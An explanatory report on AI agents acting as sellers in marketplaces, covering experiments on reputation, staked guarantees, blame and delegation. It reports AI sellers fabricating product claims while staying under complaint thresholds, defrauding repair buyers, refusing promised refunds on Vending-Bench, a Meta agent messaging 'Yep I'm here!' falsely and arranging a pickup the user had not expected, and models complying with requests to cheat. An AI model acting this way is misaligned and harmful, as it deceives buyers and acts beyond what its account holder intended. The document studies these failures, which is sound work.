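Any penalty that applies only above a threshold gives sellers a reason to lie a little. Yang and colleagues tested this by telling merchants that the marketplace ignores a low rate of complaints and that the most profitable plan was to stay just below the limit, but not what the limit was.

The merchants fabricated too often to avoid penalties, at rates of 0.47 to 0.77, and their reputations collapsed. Under CARP, they still misled between 24 and 35 percent of buyers. A perfectly calculating merchant would have kept complaints low enough to avoid any penalty, so it would have misled only 2.3 percent of buyers but could have continued indefinitely. Newer models may be better at judging how much they can fabricate without a penalty, especially if they have months of complaints to learn from.

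The team also calculated what share of buyers a perfectly calculating merchant could mislead without a penalty when complaints become less informative. If only 30 percent of misled buyers complain, it can mislead 8.8 percent of buyers. If mistaken complaints rise to 20 percent, it can mislead 12.5 percent. The system fails when misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones. With mistaken complaints at 5 percent and a forgiven band of 7.5 percent, a merchant could lie to every buyer and stay within the band once only 7.5 percent of misled buyers complain.

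These calculations seem too optimistic about highly rated sellers. They use a single complaint rate for misled buyers, but the penalty's λ of 3.6 implies that this rate falls sharply as reputation rises. Even if every misled buyer complained about a seller with no stars, only about 22 percent would complain about a five-star seller. With the same 5 percent of mistaken complaints, a five-star seller could mislead about 15 percent of its buyers before complaints reached 7.5 percent. The harsher penalty for trusted sellers wouldn't help, because it multiplies only the excess over 7.5 percent, which would be zero.

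### Services that buyers cannot judge

Complaints are least useful when buyers can't tell that they have been cheated. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, by Alexander Erlei and Lukas Meub, studies such a market, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for both sellers and buyers. It adapts an experiment that economists had already run with people.

As an illustration, suppose a customer takes a phone to a repair shop. The phone has either a small fault or a big one, with equal probability, and only the shop can tell which. A cheap repair costs the shop 2 and fixes a small fault. An expensive repair costs 6 and fixes either. A working phone is worth 10 to the customer, who can instead stay away and keep 1.6. The shop can cheat by doing the cheap repair when the phone needs the expensive one (undertreatment), doing the expensive repair when the cheap one would be enough (overtreatment),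 or doing the cheap repair and charging for the expensive one (overcharging).

Each market had four sellers and four buyers, who traded for 16 rounds. The sellers' labels stayed the same in some markets but changed at random between rounds in others, so that buyers could not recognise a seller that had cheated them. Erlei and Meub also varied the sellers' instructions. They gave some sellers no objective and told others to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximise the total payoff of both.

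The table gives the share of actual trades that involved fraud, with undertreatment counted only among buyers who had a big problem. The human figures, which Erlei and Meub reproduce for comparison, come from an experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011).

| Sellers | Undertreatment, anonymous | Undertreatment, identifiable | Overcharging, anonymous | Overcharging, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
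| People | 73% | 64% | 79% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 100% | 87% | 62% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 3% | 7% | 7% |

Making human sellers identifiable reduced both overcharging and undertreatment, though most still cheated. The results for AI sellers were less consistent. When buyers could recognise them, AI sellers with no stated objective undertreated fewer buyers but overcharged more. The increase in overcharging was measured in completed trades, which also depend on which sellers the buyers chose. Across the sellers' plans for all buyers, including those who went elsewhere, being identifiable reduced overcharging by about 2 percentage points and undertreatment by about 6.

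The effects on income are harder to interpret. Among sellers told to maximise their own payoff, Erlei and Meub report that buyers earned a total of $160 over 16 rounds when sellers were anonymous and only $55 when they were identifiable. Most of this gap probably came from buyers in the anonymous markets having more small problems, which even the cheap treatment solves, rather than from reputation. Undertreatment was universal in both cases, and average prices were close, at 3.9 and 4.1. With an even mix of big and small problems, those prices and the number of buyers who took part would give totals of about $79 and $67.

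### Why being recognisable did so little

Buyers did not punish the sellers that cheated them. Almost none traded at the high opening prices, but most started buying once competition had lowered prices, and they kept buying. A buyer who pays 4.1 and always gets the cheap treatment has its problem solved half the time and gains an average of 0.9 a round, compared with 1.6 for not trading. Sellers have little reason to stop cheating when cheated buyers keep trading.

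The sellers also knew when the market would end, which in theory leaves a self-interested seller no reason to protect its reputation in any round. The fraud in markets where sellers were told to be selfish is therefore close to what economists would predict, and doesn't show that the agents misunderstood their incentives. People in the same position cheated less than the theory predicts. A market with an uncertain end would be a fairer test of reputation.

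More importantly for marketplaces, reputation in this experiment was private to each buyer-seller pair. A cheated buyer could remember the seller, but the other three buyers learned nothing. This is much weaker than an eBay score that every later buyer can read. However, even public ratings did not keep AI sellers honest in TruthMarketTwin, the simulation by Lei and colleagues.

The seller's instructions had a far larger effect than reputation. Telling GPT-5.1 to care only about fairness nearly eliminated undertreatment, though these sellers still did unnecessary expensive work in about a quarter of cases where the problem was small. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that requests for honesty fail. The difference may be due to the goal each prompt put first, which agents in both markets largely followed. The repair market's fairness prompt made fairness the sole objective. In the catalogue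 market, the request for honesty competed with pressure to win, and in one version winning was explicitly the sole objective.

The account holder or developer usually writes that prompt. An account holder who cared only about income would not choose the fair agent, because it earned less. Sellers with no stated objective earned about 2.0 a round when anonymous and 2.2 when identifiable, while fair sellers broke even when anonymous and earned 0.9 when identifiable.

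In markets where buyers could verify which treatment they had received, sellers had to charge the matching price, and fair sellers earned more than any others. They earned about 0.9 when anonymous and 1.2 when identifiable, compared with 0.7 and 0.9 for sellers with no stated objective. The sellers with no stated objective still had an undertreatment rate of 99 percent or more. An itemised repair record might therefore improve conduct mainly by giving account holders a reason to choose fair agents, rather than by making unfair agents fairer.

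### Refunds when no rating is at stake

All five models in these two studies date from 2024 or 2025, and marketplaces can now use much more capable ones. Evidence about newer models comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, sets prices and answers emails from customers, some of whom demand refunds. According to the prompt, the agent will be judged "solely" on its final bank balance. Sales depend on factors such as price, season and weather, but the published list of factors does not include customer ratings. The simulation therefore shows how agents treat buyers when complaints have no obvious effect on sales.

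Many AI sellers treat customers badly in simulated markets. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired snack and then withheld the money. Its successor, Opus 5, paid customers $8.54 in total across six simulated years, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 had reasoned that ignoring refund emails carried no clear penalty.

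The problem persists in newer models. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), Opus 5.5 refused refunds, Grok 4.7 refused most of them, and GPT-6 Sol sold stock it had promised to pull. Conduct has not steadily improved or worsened with each release. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less.

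Refunds were a small part of the business. GPT-5.6 Sol's $655 in refunds comes to about $109 a year, a little over 1 percent of what it typically earned. Opus 5 finished about $1,560 ahead of it on average, and only about $108 of that came from paying less in refunds. If refusing refunds had lowered ratings enough to cut annual profits by even 2 percent, paying them would have been the better choice. Opus 5's reasoning suggests that it was at least looking for a penalty. It is less clear whether it would have noticed a slow fall in sales, given how the merchants in the catalogue market behaved.

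Agents may also behave worse when they believe that no real person will be harmed. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". The repair market has a similar weakness, because every agent was told that the other players were AI agents. An agent that cheats a simulated customer might treat a real one better, but it might also mistake a real customer for a simulated one.

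None of these simulations includes an account holder who watches the rating and decides what to do about it. The Vending-Bench prompt even rules one out by stating that the company the agent works for will not provide any help. In the catalogue market, the reflection note did roughly what an attentive owner might do after a bad week, and it worked much better than the score alone. But the agent received the note after every fall, and the note always treated the latest change as the cause. A human owner might be away that week, or might decide that the extra sales were worth a few complaints. To measure how often that happens, researchers would need to study real sellers who have an agent, a rating and a stake in the outcome.

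## Experiments that add staked guarantees to ratings

A bad rating hurts a seller only through later sales. It does little to deter a seller who is about to leave or can start again under a new name, and the AI merchants in the catalogue market mostly ignored bad ratings. A marketplace can instead make a seller lose money on the same sale as the false claim. eBay moved toward this by promising refunds to buyers, and two recent experiments go further by letting sellers put up money that they lose if they lie.

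### Refunds beside a badge on eBay

eBay gives its best sellers a Top-Rated Seller badge, which shoppers see in search results. It also has a buyer protection program, which refunds people whose purchases never arrive or don't match the description. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation and Regulations*, studied how the two interact. Once eBay added buyer protection, the premium that sellers earned from the badge shrank. A badge helps buyers avoid bad sellers, and that is worth less to someone who can get their money back.

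Sellers' quality improved and low-quality sellers left at a higher rate, even though the smaller premium gave sellers less reason to protect their reputations. *Reputation and Regulations* estimates that buyer protection raised total welfare, the combined value that buyers and sellers get from the marketplace, by 2.9 percent. The badge still helped buyers choose a seller, but buyer protection now also helped keep bad sellers out.

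Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013) found that in the early years of Eachnet, a Chinese site similar to eBay, stronger buyer protection was associated with worse evaluations of sellers and slower growth. In their model, protected buyers trust strangers more readily, which attracts dishonest sellers and can encourage them to cheat more. They conclude that such a policy may fail without additional incentives for sellers to be trustworthy. Who pays for the refund could therefore matter a great deal, because if the marketplace pays, the buyer is protected but the dishonest seller keeps the money.

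### How a deposit changes the payoffs

A staked guarantee is money that a seller deposits behind a claim and loses if a buyer shows the claim is false. Lei and colleagues tested the idea in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market where a high-quality product costs $4 to make and is worth $12 to a buyer, and a low-quality one costs $2 and is worth $4. The marketplace sets the price at $8 for products advertised as high quality and $3 for those advertised as low quality. A seller deposits $8 to guarantee a high-quality claim, and a buyer pays $1 to challenge the claim.

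| Sale | Seller earns | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, honestly described | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, honestly described | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality sold as high quality | $6 | −$4 |
| The same lie, guaranteed and successfully challenged | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers successfully challenge a share p of guaranteed lies, each lie earns the seller an average of 6 − 8p. An honest high-quality sale earns 4, so honesty pays better when

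6 − 8p < 4, or p > 1/4

This comparison is per item, but low-quality goods are cheaper to make, so a seller can produce more of them. Sellers in the simulation had $18 for production each round, enough to make four high-quality products earning $16 in total or nine low-quality ones earning up to $54. A seller who falsely guaranteed all nine as high-quality would earn 54 − 72p dollars, where p is the share that buyers successfully challenge. Buyers would have to challenge more than half successfully before selling four high-quality products honestly earned more.

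The deposit equals the price, so losing it costs the seller as much as a full refund would. But the marketplace holds the deposit before the sale, so the seller can't avoid the loss by closing the account or changing names. A deposit can also cover a single claim, such as "new battery", so that a seller doesn't lose it over a late parcel. This avoids a problem eBay had with its badge. *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (American Marketing Association, 2026) reports that eBay redesigned the badge because feedback could penalize sellers for things outside their control, such as a courier strike.

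The scheme's weakness is that the guarantee is optional. A seller who lies without one risks no deposit and still earns $6 if somebody buys. The scheme works well if buyers refuse high-quality claims that have no guarantee, because honest sellers then post deposits they expect to get back and liars can't sell. If buyers also accept claims without a guarantee, a calculating seller won't offer one.

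### GPT-4o on both sides of the market

In each run of TruthMarketTwin, ten sellers and ten buyers traded for ten rounds. All of them used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and remembered earlier rounds. Sellers had instructions to maximise their total profit. They chose what to make, how to describe it and, in half the conditions, whether to guarantee it. Buyers left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which appeared publicly after a delay, and sellers could eventually wipe their record by re-entering under a new identity. Lei and colleagues ran each condition five times and reported these averages:

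| Per run | Ratings only | Ratings and guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Low-quality products sold as high quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Counterfeits, the paper's term for low-quality products sold as high quality, fell from about 13 percent of sales to 3 percent. But the ratings-only market was a poor test of ratings. The marketplace fixed prices, and buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, so a bad rating never reduced a seller's income. A seller who understood this would have lied about every product. GPT-4o lied about one in eight, perhaps because it was told that higher ratings might attract more buyers, or because it tends to avoid lying.

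The results also don't show how the guarantees reduced deception. The 14 remaining counterfeits brought in $84 of profit, exactly $6 each, and buyers' total gain includes the full $4 loss on every one, so these totals show no forfeited deposits. Either sellers left their remaining lies unguaranteed, buyers didn't challenge them, or the totals leave the deposits out. The paper's tables don't show how many listings had a guarantee.

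The threat of losing a deposit may have been enough to change sellers' conduct, although they could have avoided it and kept lying, since buyers also bought unguaranteed products. Or sellers may have responded to the wording of their instructions, which in the guarantee market explained what a seller would lose if a buyer caught it making a misleading claim. That would fit the results from the catalogue market, where an explicit note about losses changed conduct much more than a falling score did. Lei and colleagues found that sellers' written reasoning shifted from repairing trust to product quality and truthful marketing, which they interpret as a change in how the agents thought. But agents that had just read several lines about guarantees and misleading claims might produce similar reasoning without such a change.

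Part of the gain in profit came from higher output. The sales figures imply that sellers spent about 64 percent of their production budgets in the ratings-only market and 92 percent when guarantees were available. Honest sellers could have spent the full budget in either market.

### What sellers planned and what they did

Lei and colleagues also asked ratings-only sellers about their intentions in every round, without storing the questions in the agents' memories. Each question offered an exploitative answer and an honest one. Sellers chose to exploit the final round 100 percent of the time, and to re-enter under a new identity 63.4 percent of the time. They less often chose to exploit buyers' ignorance at the start of the market (43.4 percent), cut prices to build up a reputation quickly (23.2 percent) or cheat before delayed ratings appeared (16.2 percent).

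The wording of the questions probably raised the two highest figures. The question about the final round asked sellers to imagine that the market was about to close and their reputation would disappear. It then offered the option of switching to low quality "to maximize profit", which was already their stated goal. The question about re-entry told all sellers, including those that had always been honest, that they had collected many bad reviews through fraud.

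Their actions were much less extreme. Sellers re-entered the market 10.6 times per run, out of 100 decisions. In the runs with round-by-round results, they sold 48.2 low-quality products in the first round and between 10 and 13 in each later round, including the last. If all ten had spent their full budgets on the plan they described, they could have made 90 low-quality products in the last round. The sellers discussed deception more in their reasoning from round eight onwards. GPT-4o evidently identified the incentive to cheat at the end but mostly didn't act on it.

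### Sellers that could talk to each other

In a second set of conditions, Lei and colleagues gave sellers a shared message channel and opened it with bad news about higher platform fees, a price war or a large loan payment due within a week. They expected financial pressure to encourage deception. Yet sellers in these ratings-only markets deceived far fewer buyers than in the original one:

| Opening message | Counterfeits, ratings only | Counterfeits, with guarantees |
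|---|---|---|
| None, and no channel | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Opening the channel with one of these messages was therefore associated with a fall of about 80 percent, compared with 69 percent for guarantees. Every condition with a channel also included bad news, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The paper is also inconsistent about the first row, because a passage in the appendix describes communication as active in those runs.

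In the ratings-only runs used to measure sellers' intentions, sellers listed an average of 131.6 counterfeits, almost three times the 45.8 in the main comparison. Because the same model's deception can range from 7 to 132 products without any guarantee, the fall from 45.8 to 14.0 with guarantees is only modest evidence of how much they would help elsewhere.

Lei and colleagues argue that a price war limits the mechanism because shrinking margins make honesty less attractive. But the price war existed only in the message. Prices stayed fixed, so margins didn't change, and the counts varied so much between the five runs that the weaker effect could be chance. Even in a real price war, a $1 cut would reduce the profit from an honest high-quality sale and from a lie about quality by the same amount. Buyers would still need to catch one in four lies backed by a guarantee to make honesty the better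 choice on each item.

### People buying from automated sellers

Guarantees work only if buyers prefer products that carry them, and testing that preference requires an experiment in which buyers can't afford everything. In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) ran a market with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of product sales. They report that automated sellers deceived buyers and that staked claims limited the deception.

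Lei and colleagues describe those sellers as driven by language models. However, an April 2025 draft by the same four researchers, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces*, describes seven bots that followed fixed scripts. Both papers report 250 participants and 5,208 rounds, so they probably describe the same experiment. If so, the experiment is good evidence of how people shop but little evidence of how a language model sells.

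In the draft's design, each participant played up to seven rounds as a buyer and could choose up to three of seven products per round. Half the participants saw only prices, brand names and ratings. The other half also saw which products had a guarantee and how many challenges each seller had lost. One seller bot was always honest and one always cheated. Others changed their behavior over time. The "politician", for example, built trust with honest sales before cheating. Any bot could drop its brand name and bad ratings for free.

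A high-quality product cost the seller 6 to make and a low-quality one cost 2. Both sold for 10, or 12 with a guarantee. The draft's regression estimates, for sellers with the same rating, imply the following:

| Type of listing | Chance of selling in a round | Average round of first sale |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings-only market | 37% | 5.1 |
| Guarantee market, no guarantee | 19% | 6.6 |
| Guarantee market, with guarantee | 49% | 3.2 |

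People clearly preferred guaranteed products, even though these cost 20 percent more. The draft's main claim is that a guarantee has nearly twice the economic value of a reputation signal. That ratio compares having a guarantee with a one-unit difference in ratings, so it would change with a different rating scale. The fall in sales of unguaranteed products is more informative, because it means that leaving the guarantee off put sellers at a disadvantage.

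That price was large enough to affect whether sellers gained by lying. Sellers bore the cost of products they failed to sell, so in the ratings-only market, a false listing earned an average of about 1.7 and an honest one lost about 2.3. In the guarantee market, an honest guaranteed listing lost about 0.1 and a false unguaranteed one lost about 0.15. Guarantees removed the advantage of lying, but honest listings lost only slightly less than false ones. This calculation is rough because it assumes that honest and dishonest sellers have equal ratings.

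The experiment gives weaker evidence that deposits deter lies. In Mehta's presentation of an earlier pilot, *Improving the Governance of Digital Platforms with Interactive Marketplace Experiments*, the scripts never guaranteed a false claim. If the main experiment used the same rules, every guaranteed claim that participants saw was true, so they had good reason to trust the label. The bots changed their conduct depending on whether products sold, but they could not respond to the risk of losing a deposit. The draft reports that false claims fell when guarantees were available, but notes that this result still needed statistical testing.

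Both studies found fewer false claims and higher seller profits with guarantees, but their results for buyers differed. GPT-4o buyers gained almost twice as much in the guarantee market, while human buyers gained less than they did with ratings alone. The human buyers paid 12 for a guaranteed product worth 14, leaving them a gain of 2 instead of 4, and they had no extra money to cover the higher price. Sales fell by 11.4 percent. Some participants also wasted money challenging true claims, apparently hoping to win the deposit. In TruthMarketTwin, a guarantee added nothing to the price. To benefit buyers, a marketplace would therefore need to keep the price premium for guarantees small, but sellers would then have less reason to offer them.

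### Who decides whether a claim was false

In both experiments, the software settled every challenge correctly because it had data on the true quality of every product. A marketplace would lack that data and need a judge. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* proposes an anonymous jury of users, and notes that Xianyu and the food delivery service Meituan already use such juries to settle disputes.

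Jury mistakes can make it profitable to challenge honest sellers. In TruthMarketTwin, a challenge costs $1 and wins $8, so buyers can make money on average from baseless challenges if the jury upholds more than one in eight of them. If every buyer challenges, and the jury upholds 80 percent of valid challenges and 20 percent of baseless ones, a seller who lies loses an average of $0.40. Honesty is still more profitable, but the honest seller's profit falls from $4 to $2.40, and honest sellers might stop offering guarantees.

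A higher fee would help. At $2, a baseless challenge would lose the buyer $0.40 on average, while a valid one would still gain $4.40. *100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)* (Harper and Bambauer, 2026) discusses a similar scheme that the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Michael Gilbert proposed for news stories. Arbel and Gilbert suggest a fee of less than 10 percent of the deposit, subject to a minimum, and recognise that a low fee invites baseless challenges while a high one can deter valid ones. On an $8 deposit, their percentage would come to less than 80 cents, which would discourage baseless challenges only if the jury upheld fewer than one in ten of them.

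A seller can also choose which claims to guarantee. An agent could put a deposit behind a phone's storage capacity, which is easy to check, and then falsely claim that the battery is new. A buyer who sees a "guaranteed" label at the top of the listing may assume that it covers both claims. The label would have to appear beside the claim it covers, and that claim would have to be specific enough for a jury to test, which "great battery life" is not.

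### Guaranteeing what buyers cannot check

Buyers in both experiments learned the true quality of everything they bought, but buyers can't check a credence attribute, such as whether honey is organic, even after the purchase. Someone who buys a $10 jar of ordinary honey labelled organic has no reason to challenge the claim, so the seller can guarantee it with little risk. Harper and Bambauer warn that a false guarantee can make a claim more believable until somebody challenges it. A false guarantee that nobody challenges therefore helps the dishonest seller.

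Somebody could pay for a laboratory test, but a deposit on one jar would rarely cover it. If a test costs $100 and a sceptical buyer thinks there is a 10 percent chance the claim is false, the deposit would have to exceed $1,000 to make the test worth buying. A seller could reasonably put up that much for a batch of 500 jars, at $2 a jar, if one failed test forfeited the whole deposit. The larger deposit would give rival beekeepers and professional testers, as well as buyers, a reason to pay for a test.

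Some claims can't be verified by testing the product. A laboratory may find pesticide in honey, but it can't tell whether the beekeeper paid the workers fairly. To check such claims, the marketplace needs supplier documents or inspections, and a deposit adds a penalty only if one of these shows the claim is false.

### Whose money backs an agent's claim

An account holder who puts up the deposit has a stronger reason to check the agent. In the earlier phone example, when buyers exposed 4 percent of false battery claims, each lie earned the account holder 5 and cost 3.6 in later income. If the account holder also lost a deposit of 110 each time a lie was exposed, each lie would cost 8 on average, just enough to make checking the agent worthwhile. A successful challenge would also identify the false claim, which a one-star rating may not do.

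But the account holder may never have seen that claim. If the agent can post deposits by itself, it can risk the account holder's money on a claim it made up. Requiring approval for each guarantee would show a person the claim before the sale, although busy sellers might approve guarantees as readily as Amazon's sellers accept their assistant's recommendations. An account holder who profits from the agent's lies could also keep guarantees off, at least while buyers still accept listings without them.

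Deposits also tie up money. If sellers in TruthMarketTwin had to fund them from their $18 budgets, a guaranteed high-quality product would use up $12. The remaining $6 would pay for three low-quality ones, for a total profit of $7. A seller could instead earn $9 by making nine low-quality products and describing them honestly. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of guarantees depends on how sellers finance the deposits. Someone selling their belongings to clear out a flat might not have the money for a deposit.

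The developer could pay instead. Suppose its agent writes a million guaranteed listings, 1 percent of them contain a false claim, and buyers successfully challenge a quarter of those. With deposits of $8, the developer would lose $20,000, or two cents per listing. Halving the number of false claims would save it $10,000. The developer, which can correct the model, would then have a direct reason to do so, even if each account holder had noticed only one or two complaints.

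Having the developer put up the deposit would also let account holders cheat the developer. A seller could upload photographs of a working phone, let the agent guarantee its condition and ship a broken one, leaving the developer to compensate the buyer. A seller could even have a friend buy the phone and collect the deposit. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) analyses delegation to AI agents as a principal-agent relationship, and calls for better ways to detect misconduct and manage conflicts between the two parties. For guarantees, that would mean recording where each claim came from. The developer could then pay when its agent made up a claim about the battery, and the account holder could pay when they told the agent to make it up.

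## Who takes the blame: an incident, experiments and the law

Penalizing the right party for an agent's false claim requires knowing who was responsible for it. A keyboard sale in Toronto in September 2026 showed that this can be hard to determine even when the seller, the agent and the developer each give an account of what happened.

### The keyboard sale

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology on YouTube, was selling an MX Keys Mini keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. As an experiment, he let Meta's new personal agent, Muse, handle his listings for the day. Meta had announced that Muse could open a browser and fill out forms for users, and "negotiate on their behalf", according to the *Winnipeg Free Press* article *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026).

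Late that night, Robb learned that Muse had accepted what he called a "lowball price", given the buyer his address and arranged a pickup. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, gives the times from a message that Muse sent Robb:

- **About 9:15pm:** The buyer reached Robb's building and messaged several times. Nobody came down.
- **9:27pm:** Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!" Robb was out.
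- **9:38pm:** The buyer left and gave Robb a negative rating.

Muse then apologised to the buyer from Robb's account and offered to try again another day. The Guardian reviewed messages from the exchange and reported a wait of about 20 minutes, but the evidence for the rating is Muse's own message.

Robb and Meta disagreed about whether he had authorised any of this. David Singleton, an executive on the Muse team, said in similar cases Meta had consistently found that Muse was following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that, at that stage, Muse might have overstepped its permissions or used ones that Robb had given it.

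It was mostly the latter. Robb had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, and after reviewing the activity with Meta he learned that this covered a reply template containing his pickup address. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or inviting somebody over. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) quotes Singleton as saying that Meta's review found "no breach of privacy controls". Both men could be right, because the software may have respected a setting that Robb misunderstood. They still disagree about whether permission to answer messages should include permission to agree to a sale.

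On another item, Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta admitted that this was the agent's error (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*).

Meta had foreseen part of the problem. At Muse's launch, its executives said that people who have to approve every small action may start approving requests by reflex, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse was therefore supposed to ask about sensitive actions and carry out lower-risk ones that the user had already authorised. In this case, a stranger came to Robb's home because of an answer to a buyer's question, which sounds like a low-risk action.

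### Where the consequences landed

| Party | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Buyer | A wasted trip, though he and Robb later made amends |
| Robb | A stranger at his building and, by Muse's account, a negative rating |
| Muse | An order never to agree to a pickup without asking, then the loss of access to most of Robb's apps |
| Meta | Bad publicity, an investigation and, according to Robb, a plan to make the permission prompt clearer |

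The rating affected only Robb's account. Meta investigated because Robb's posts spread on social media, and few people selling a keyboard can count on that. To anyone who saw only the rating, a seller who promised to be home and then didn't appear would look like a rude human.

Robb could trace the rating to its cause because Muse told him what it had done. If he had seen only the rating, he would have had to search the message history for a conversation he didn't know about.

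The rating may also mislead later buyers, because Muse stopped handling Robb's sales once he disconnected it from most of his apps. While Muse was running the account, the rating was a fair warning that a buyer might be left waiting.

### Blame when people delegate to people

Economists studied how delegation changes conduct and blame long before AI agents sold goods for people. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) had some people divide money between themselves and a passive recipient. Others chose an agent to divide it for them and could switch agents between rounds. The agents earned money by being chosen, so they competed for clients. People tended to pick the agents who gave away the least, and recipients received less than when people divided the money themselves.

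People in that experiment didn't have to ask for a selfish division, because they could go back to the agent whose results they liked. An account holder can likewise try three selling agents and keep the one with the highest sales, without learning that it exaggerates.

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied who gets punished when a choice can be delegated. In each group of four, one participant could either give everyone 5 points or give 9 each to themselves and one other member, leaving 1 each for the remaining two. That participant could also delegate the choice to the other member who would get 9. Afterwards, one of the two who stood to get only 1 point could pay to reduce the others' earnings.

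Whoever chose the unequal division received most of the punishment. This was true even when the first person delegated the choice to the second, although the first could have guaranteed an equal division by choosing it. The chance to avoid punishment was also a strong motive for delegating.

An intermediary can attract blame even with little power. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, Oexl and Grossman (2013) let intermediaries choose only between two unfair divisions. People still punished the intermediaries, and they punished delegators less than those who made an unfair choice directly. Intermediaries escaped this extra blame when they could only trigger a random draw.

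In these experiments, a victim could take points from either the person who delegated or the person who chose. A marketplace buyer can't target punishment this way, and Robb's buyer could rate only Robb. A single rating for the account therefore prevents an account holder from shifting the penalty to an agent, but it also penalizes somebody like Robb for an agent's mistake.

### Asking for profit without asking for a lie

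An account holder may be less innocent than Robb. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine. Participants privately saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, and reporting all sixes would earn 60.

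In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each possible roll. Others picked a dataset for the machine to learn from, and could see whether the reports in it matched the rolls. The last group set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How people reported | Share who were honest |
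|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | About 75% |
| Picked an example dataset | About 50% |
| Set the dial | About 15% |

A second study with 801 people let them choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

The 15 percent figure probably makes people look more dishonest than they are. Köbis and colleagues counted anyone who moved the dial at all towards profit as at least partly dishonest. Some participants may not have seen one notch as a request to lie, although the pattern held when the team changed the labels at the ends of the dial. Cheating also carried no risk of a bad rating, and the money came from the researchers rather than a disappointed buyer.

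For selling agents, the finding means that the design of the settings page matters a lot. A slider between "accurate description" and "highest price" would work much like the dial. Fewer sellers would use a box that required them to type "say the battery is new even if it isn't". A seller who moves the slider can truthfully say they never asked for a lie, but if buyers notice the false claim and report it, the account's rating falls regardless of what the seller intended.

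Instructions in ordinary language produced less cheating than the dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both human and machine agents, and classified 25 percent of those instructions as asking for some dishonesty. Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans.

Human and machine agents nearly always complied when people asked for honesty, but they differed when asked to cheat. The team recruited 975 people to act as the human agents, and about half of those who received a request to cheat fully refused, even though they were paid to comply. GPT-4 overwhelmingly complied, and the team found the same problem with GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Strongly worded prohibitions that named the specific task most reduced the models' compliance with requests to cheat, but usually didn't eliminate it. These models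 are two or more years old, and later ones may refuse more often.

Shop assistants who refused to lie therefore used to hinder dishonest shopkeepers, without any help from reputation systems. When a seller uses a compliant AI agent instead, marketplaces have to rely more on ratings to deter dishonesty.

Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people cooperated more when they delegated to agents in a game where a group had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Choosing an agent committed them to a plan before they were tempted to hold back. Similarly, a seller who tells an agent in January to disclose every scratch might be glad of the rule in June, when describing an expensive camera honestly would cost them money.

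### How people divide blame among user, AI and developer

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States to judge a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In one study, about 160 participants read one of three versions, which varied in how much the user had told the AI to do. They rated how much blame each party deserved from 0 to 100, and the two scores did not have to add up to 100.

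| What the user asked for | Blame on the AI | Blame on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking accounts | 47 | 87 |
| Make money, with the method left to the AI | 74 | 50 |
| Neither, because the AI chose the goal and the method | 73 | 49 |

Users got much less blame when they left the method to the AI. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. A seller who tells an agent to "get the best price you can" may therefore look about as blameworthy as one whose agent decided by itself to start selling things.

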